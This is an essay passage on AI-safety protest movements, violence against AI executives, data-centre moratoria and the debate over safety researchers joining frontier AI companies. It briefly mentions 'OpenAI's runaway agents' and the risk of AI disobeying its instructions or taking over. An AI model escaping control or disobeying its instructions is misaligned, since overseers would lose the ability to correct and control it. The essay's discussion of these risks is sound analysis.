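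Insiders also failed to win some modest requests. A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, accept outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Several AI companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A weaker law, mostly about transparency, passed a year later. Some campaigners concluded that modest requests had achieved little and that they might as well ask for a pause.

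### From an open letter to the streets

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major lab paused, and Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced a new AI company that July. Paul Berg's 1974 letter on gene splicing did win a pause, because Berg and his co-signers led the field they wanted to halt, whereas few signers of the 2023 letter could stop any training themselves.

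The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Guido Reichstadter and another member, who both wanted civil disobedience, left to start Stop AI in 2024, though Holly Elmore, who runs the separate PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out".

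In 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Others fasted in Britain and India. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. The hunger strikes drew press coverage, but neither company stopped developing its models.

That October the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. These conditions might take decades to meet, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio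 and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The US government has not adopted anything similar.

The demonstrations of 2026 were larger than earlier ones, though still small.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | London, past AI companies' offices | About 300 at the peak, or 500 over the day by an organiser's count | Slow down |
| March | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | Between a few dozen and about 200 | Company heads should promise to pause if all the others do |
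| 20 October | 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office | Freeze AI development until there are rules |
| 19 November | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | More than 100 | Ban recursive self-improvement |
| 21 November | London | About 1,000 | Pause the most advanced systems |
| 5 December | London, to Downing Street | Hundreds | State controls on AI and data centres |

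The growth in protests is clearest in London. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* says that a PauseAI protest there in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, both put the November rally at about 1,000. By comparison, roughly a million people marched for a nuclear freeze in New York in 1982, and that campaign did not achieve one.

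Within six months of the March 2026 march in San Francisco, the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown, which was close to what the marchers had demanded. The march, described in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, probably contributed little to their decision. OpenAI's runaway agents and pressure from the companies' own staff had given them more immediate reasons.

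When Anthropic went public in November, protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026)). Amodei had just proposed only slowing that process, by two or three months per model.

### Marching for different reasons

The February march brought together PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new British group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. A children's illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", a computing graduate feared human extinction, and many others talked about data centres and the water they use.

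Pull the Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. The October walkout was broader still. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders from civil rights groups and trade unions created its organiser, Irreplaceable. The partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco march. The same page quotes a warning that AI "could kill all humans", with the same odds that Evan Hubinger gave in September.

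People whose main fear about AI is extinction need allies because few others share their priority. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people will turn out to protest over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but not over rich technologists' talk of extinction. Unions and community groups also bring members who vote and organisers who know how to run a campaign.

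The commentator Anton Leicht thinks safety advocates risk too much by allying with groups that have other concerns about AI. He considers the advocates' credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation their best assets, and thinks a badly run popular movement could damage both. He also expects whatever law eventually passes to address the allies' concerns instead of extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects passionate but misinformed people to overwhelm such an alliance, and cites arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

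Leicht's second worry depends on what the coalition asks for. A company could pay illustrators, run its data centres on clean power and recycled water, and go on training more dangerous models. Similarly, moving the interceptors out of the suburbs could have ended the missile defence dispute of 1969. A demand for a freeze on AI development would be harder to satisfy with such concessions, because a freeze would give the illustrator, the nurse and the person who fears extinction some of what each wants. PauseAI US takes roughly this approach. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, says it welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

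### Opinion polls and data centres

Most Americans share the campaigners' unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent held that view, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreeing. Only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

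People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want to stop it, and they may not vote on the issue. The nuclear freeze was also popular, yet Reagan won by a landslide in 1984. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapprove of his handling of AI. But the Democrats had gained little from this by September, when 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party on the subject.

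Opponents of data centres have had more success, at least locally. They can point to a particular site, and a council can refuse permission for it. Pi and colleagues list tangible harm among the conditions that help a campaign against AI, and note that activists blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. The city of St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August 2025.

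The campaign has since reached Congress. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Sanders had called for a moratorium in December 2025, before he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading advocates of a halt to superintelligence, in February 2026.

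On 17 November, two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers, a group of their House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the energy and commerce committee, also backs a national moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress*. Trump wants more data centres and would probably veto the bill, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

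If the bill passed, it would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could still train models in their existing data centres and build new ones abroad. The bill might also give AI companies a reason to accept a safety law, since construction could not restart without one.

### Violence and the campaigners' response

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and had then disappeared. Goldman reported that he was still missing five months later.

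On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). That spring someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026).

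Campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had no role in the group, that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, and that moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped using the forum after being told it would.

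Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, argues that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without a peaceful movement they would act alone. Supporters of that view point to climate campaigners, who have warned of disaster for decades without prompting a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners say everyone may die within ten years. In this case, both groups' rules kept violent talk off their forums, but the suspect did not take up a peaceful alternative.

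Stop AI has continued to break the law nonviolently. In August 2026 the protester Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although Reichstadter was booked into San Francisco's county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI.

### Does campaigning cost access?

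Insiders' main complaint is that protest makes officials less willing to listen to anyone who worries about AI. Leicht, quoted by Transformer, warns that a popular campaign links serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". The risk is greatest in the executive branch, where three or four people may decide a country's AI policy. An adviser who alienates one of them has few others to approach, while a campaigner who annoys one member of parliament can try hundreds more.

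Some organisations fear this association. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. There is much less evidence that officials have shut out moderate advisers because of protesters.

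Campaigners answer that access without public backing does not last. Their best example is Biden's order, which took years of quiet work and which Trump revoked. But the British institute and the AI Act also lacked a mass movement, and both survived. Repealing the Act would require the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments, while any president can cancel a predecessor's order. The institute had less legal protection, but ministers of both parties found it useful. Public backing is therefore one way to make a policy last, along with passing a law and creating an institution that the next government will want.

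In June 2026 Trump, who had opposed most AI regulation, ordered a voluntary scheme that would let the government see the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The same month his Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A few officials took these steps without a vote in Congress, which supports the insiders' view of where power lies. But outsiders cannot easily check how the scheme works, and the next president could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

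The midterm elections favour the campaigners. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, claimed by the spring to have raised $140 million, far more than any protest group. Data centres still became a major issue, and senior Democrats endorsed a national moratorium within two weeks of winning. Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, so the result was not a verdict on AI. But it put people who want a moratorium in line to run some of the committees that would write one. They will need advisers who can tell them what a law that "safeguards the public" should contain.

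## The argument over joining AI companies

Many of the people best placed to advise on such a law work for the companies it would restrain. People who fear AI disagree about whether they should work for those companies.

Two recruits to Anthropic have defended their choice in detail. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, joined in 2025 and explained why in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that July. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed him from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Carlsmith had been there almost seven years, much of it studying whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he left to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave.

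Neither man thinks the industry is safe. Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and wrote that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

### The case for joining

Karnofsky describes three ways of reducing risk that work best for a company with some of the strongest models. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same. It can also study powerful models and publish what it finds, giving regulators evidence and tested policies.

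Karnofsky compares the first method to a campaign for hens funded by Open Philanthropy. Many animal campaigners had been urging people to go vegan and hoping for a ban on factory farming. They had more success asking grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, because the promise cost little and a few protesters were bad publicity. He roughly estimates that companies have kept half of these promises, perhaps more. The method works only for measures that demand little of companies, and he accepts that AI risk cannot fall to a low level without government rules.

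There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), Anthropic's 2023 safety policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. But Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to halt development, which was the most demanding promise in the original policy.

Carlsmith's own job offers more direct influence. If AI systems do much of the world's work, their character and instructions will matter a great deal, and the developer writes them. He concedes the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, and that writing a rule against taking over the world is easier than enforcing it.

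Karnofsky rejects the common criticism that the race is a trap in which every company would prefer to go slowly, so anyone who joins makes matters worse for all. He thinks too many people in the industry doubt the danger or don't mind it, and that they would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance of winning. If everyone who shares his fears left, he thinks progress would slow slightly, but the loss of cautious people would outweigh that benefit. The heads of several rival companies have since backed a slowdown, while continuing to compete. Their support suggests that more of the industry might agree to one than he supposed.

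### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that a fair comparison must also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be strengthening governments or independent evaluators.

He also distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks the company might one day have to drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

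Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs so many of the people who work on AI safety. They may come to think alike, people may become reluctant to criticise the company, and the field would suffer badly if the company went wrong. He took a job there anyway because he thought it suited him better than the alternatives. Some critics say this movement of talent has also weakened universities, which could have supplied independent critics and advisers to governments.

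Before joining, he negotiated the right to keep writing about AI. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that social pressure could still restrain him, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

### Speeding up the race

The simplest argument against joining is that these companies exist to build more powerful AI, so most jobs there bring dangerous systems closer. Safety research can do this too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers regard it as a safety technique because it makes models easier to control, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

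Critics who advise against every job at a frontier company expect commercial pressure to favour profitable safety work. They also doubt that a worried employee could warn others in time. The company may show its most sensitive information only to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, since the company can move them away from important work afterwards. If the danger grows gradually, there may never be an obvious moment to use it.

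These are good reasons not to join merely to keep watch. They are weaker when the job is a specific task, such as protecting a model from theft, because that work reduces a risk even if the employee never influences the company's leaders.

### Promises that companies take back

In late 2025 a critic of Anthropic collected cases in which the company appeared to have broken commitments. Some early investors had understood that it would not release models more capable than its rivals', but in March 2024 it released one that it described as ahead of theirs. In its October 2023 safety policy, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A later version omitted the promise without listing the change. Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped enforcing them in July 2024, after the practice became public.

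The critic also doubted that Anthropic's governance could hold its leaders to such promises. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the directors, but at the time outsiders could not see the investors' agreement that might limit those directors' power over the chief executive.

The best reply was that changing one's mind is different from deceiving people, and that calling a company untrustworthy means little unless the critic says which standard it failed or how its rivals compare. One defender pointed out that Anthropic employs many people who had left OpenAI over such behaviour, so its leaders would struggle to keep up a deliberate deception. He thought self-serving beliefs and ordinary carelessness were more likely.

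That reply answers the charge of bad faith, but an employee who relies on a company's promise needs to know whether the company will keep it, and even sincere leaders can talk themselves out of keeping a promise. The critic's most practical suggestion was that employees write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, so that they could notice if their standards had shifted along with the company's.

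### Respectability and silence

A well-known safety researcher who joins an AI company may lead outsiders to think the company has the danger under control. Carlsmith published his reservations partly to prevent this. Other writers go further and argue that anyone inside who would prefer an international ban to the present race should say so publicly, because governments are unlikely to propose a ban if the experts closest to the technology seem content. Speaking out also carries some risk, which helps outsiders distinguish people who joined to reduce the danger from people who are there for the salary.

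A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was politically infeasible, and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the people he hoped to influence. He was more optimistic about circulating a memo inside the company. He added that the many groups within a large company have different aims, so a nervous press office is weak evidence of whether research leaders will adopt a safer method.

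This is close to the reasoning of the officials James Thomson described, who kept quiet to stay effective. It isn't necessarily wrong, since a private memo can work. But a former OpenAI researcher recalled feeling afraid to speak publicly even when he could not name a consequence to fear. The July 2026 letter and public support for Jacob Coxon's warning suggest that some employees had overestimated the risk of speaking out, though some chief executives supported the letter, and it asked for much less than a ban.

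### Shares and judgement

Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who reports that a model is too dangerous to release may lose a lot of money if the company acts on the report. After Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, one reader argued that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not hold a stake in its success.

An Anthropic employee replied that he never noticed his shares affecting him when he argued for costly safety measures. He thought friendships, status and the pleasure of being well informed biased him far more. His testimony is weak evidence, because people don't notice everything that influences them. If friendships are the larger problem, that is a reason to guard against both social and financial bias.

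Carlsmith kept his shares for the time being. He wanted to give some of the money away, but acknowledged that he also valued security and the freedom to choose later work. He argued that if safety staff were asked to refuse shares, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more powerful. Researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose to work on making models more powerful instead. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this.

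Some employees have instead pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic matches part of what they give, by as much as three to one for early staff. A pledge reduces the personal conflict of interest, but the donor still has a reason to want a high share price. If an employee gives $1 million in shares, the company adds $3 million more, and the price then halves, the charity loses $2 million.

Karnofsky's conflict of interest is harder to remove because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He argues that nobody would have treated him as neutral no matter where he worked. That makes joining more reasonable for him than for someone who would lose their independence by joining, and he does not claim that everyone concerned about AI should do the same.

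### Which jobs?

80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in 2024. When it reposted *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* on a forum, it said the previous year's events had made it more concerned about these companies. The article's overall answer is "it's complicated", and it distinguishes jobs mainly by whether they reduce danger or speed up development.

| Kind of work | Advice | Main consideration |
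|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling and understanding models | Consider it | Often reduces risk by more than it speeds up AI, though experts disagree about which research does |
| Protecting models from theft | Consider it | Probably useful even at an irresponsible company |
| Safety policy and governance | Consider it | Useful, but the company is helping to write rules for itself |
| Making models larger or more efficient | Avoid it unless you trust the company's leaders | Contributes most directly to the race |
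| Sales, marketing, fundraising and most operations | Avoid it unless you trust the company's leaders | Helps the whole company grow |

80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight in the decision whether to join an AI company. It also warns against joining mainly to change a company's culture, though it regards changing the culture as a possible bonus.

80,000 Hours advises people who do join to keep friends and professional contacts outside the company, so that not everyone they talk to depends on its success. It also advises them to notice if their duties change, since it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other work, and to save enough money to be able to quit. Pay often rewards people for staying, and some have stayed longer than they thought they should. To judge a company, 80,000 Hours suggests looking at what it spends money on, because the employees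 an applicant meets have already chosen to believe in the company.

This advice is more useful than a blanket yes or no, but its author is not entirely independent. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder. The table also describes jobs as they are when people accept them, but an engineer hired to study dangerous behaviour may later find that the same work improves the next product.

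### Access without a job

Some of these conflicts arise because companies usually give access, influence, shares and a social circle to the same people. Supporters of a larger role for partial insiders want to separate these four things. For example, an outside researcher might need access to a model's internal workings but not shares or a say in when the company releases it.

They advise researchers to ask which kind of access a project requires before deciding that only an employee could do it. A researcher could test a method on a model whose weights anyone can download, then ask a company to let them repeat the test on its private model. Becoming the recognised expert on a narrow subject helps, as does belonging to an organisation with good security. They also advise against giving up the right to criticise the company, which is probably an outsider's main advantage over an employee.

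Wider access makes secrets harder to protect. Supporters reply that companies already give their own staff different levels of access, so they could do the same for outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access on roughly these terms.

Partial insiders such as evaluators lack the power employees have to hold up a company's work by leaving. If the evaluators walked out of Anthropic, the company would lose credibility, but it could carry on building models. Evaluators are better placed to warn the public of a danger than to stop the work that causes it.

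### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The atomic scientists argued about many of the same questions, but their experience may be a poor guide. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They deal mostly with strategy, treaties, international institutions and safety regulation, and much less with whether a scientist should take a job. Hatz finds that the comparison can still be useful where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and cautionary examples of policies that fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The works acknowledge that a single case cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

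Private companies lead AI development, whereas the American government soon took control of work on the bomb. General Groves could hold Szilard's petition until it no longer mattered. AI researchers can move to another employer or speak to the press, within the limits of their contracts, and legislators can regulate a company without giving up a weapon of their own. But a researcher who leaves one company may strengthen a rival, which was not a danger when Rotblat left Los Alamos.

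Skilled staff are also scarcer relative to demand, so a few AI researchers have more bargaining power than Rotblat had, and more to lose.

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI has customers and earns its makers billions of dollars. A pause in development therefore costs a company revenue and may reduce the value of its employees' shares. The commercial market also gives outsiders some influence, because customers can leave and investors can worry about lawsuits. The campaigns against CFCs and genetically modified crops may be better guides to that kind of pressure than anything in nuclear history.

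Hatz also notes that there is no broad agreement about the danger of AI like the agreement about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima. Scientists who warned of nuclear war in 1946 did not have to prove that the bomb worked, whereas researchers who warn today of human extinction from AI are describing something that has not happened, and colleagues with the same information may disagree.

Rapid change makes any precedent less reliable. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may shift faster than researchers can study it. Paul Doty's group spent years building trust with Soviet scientists, but someone who joins an AI company now may see its policies, leaders and models all change within two years.

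Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could produce "millions of person-years" of useful work, much of it on safety, before anyone builds something far more powerful. That requires the leading company to be a few months ahead of its rivals. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ord found that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that a leading AI project would also leak its ideas and have rivals close behind it. The time for safety work could then be very short.

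### When AI does the research

Nuclear history has no good parallel for a technology that replaces the people who develop it. Governments always needed physicists to design better bombs, whereas AI is already taking over part of the work of building its successors.

By Karnofsky's estimate, producing even one million person-years of work in three months would take the equivalent of four million people working full time. He hopes that much of this labour will go into safety, but a company could use it to replace researchers who refuse to make its models more powerful.

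How much power staff lose as AI takes over research depends on what the AI still cannot do. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 200 of them walk out. If people do all the research, the company loses a fifth of it. If AI later does nine tenths of the work independently, the same walkout reduces the company's research by only 2 per cent. But if every project still needs a person to choose the question or check the answer, losing 200 people could delay a fifth of the projects. The remaining experts might then be harder to replace than before, until AI could do their part too.

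According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, staff at frontier companies have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". 80,000 Hours does not explain why, but automation is a plausible reason. Automation would weaken the usual case for keeping quiet now to have more influence later, because a researcher could reach a senior post just as the company stopped needing researchers.

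Automation might make work like Carlsmith's more important. If AI systems do most of the research, their instructions could affect what they will build and whether they report a danger. But the company would still control those instructions and could rewrite them after the people who drafted them had lost the power to object.
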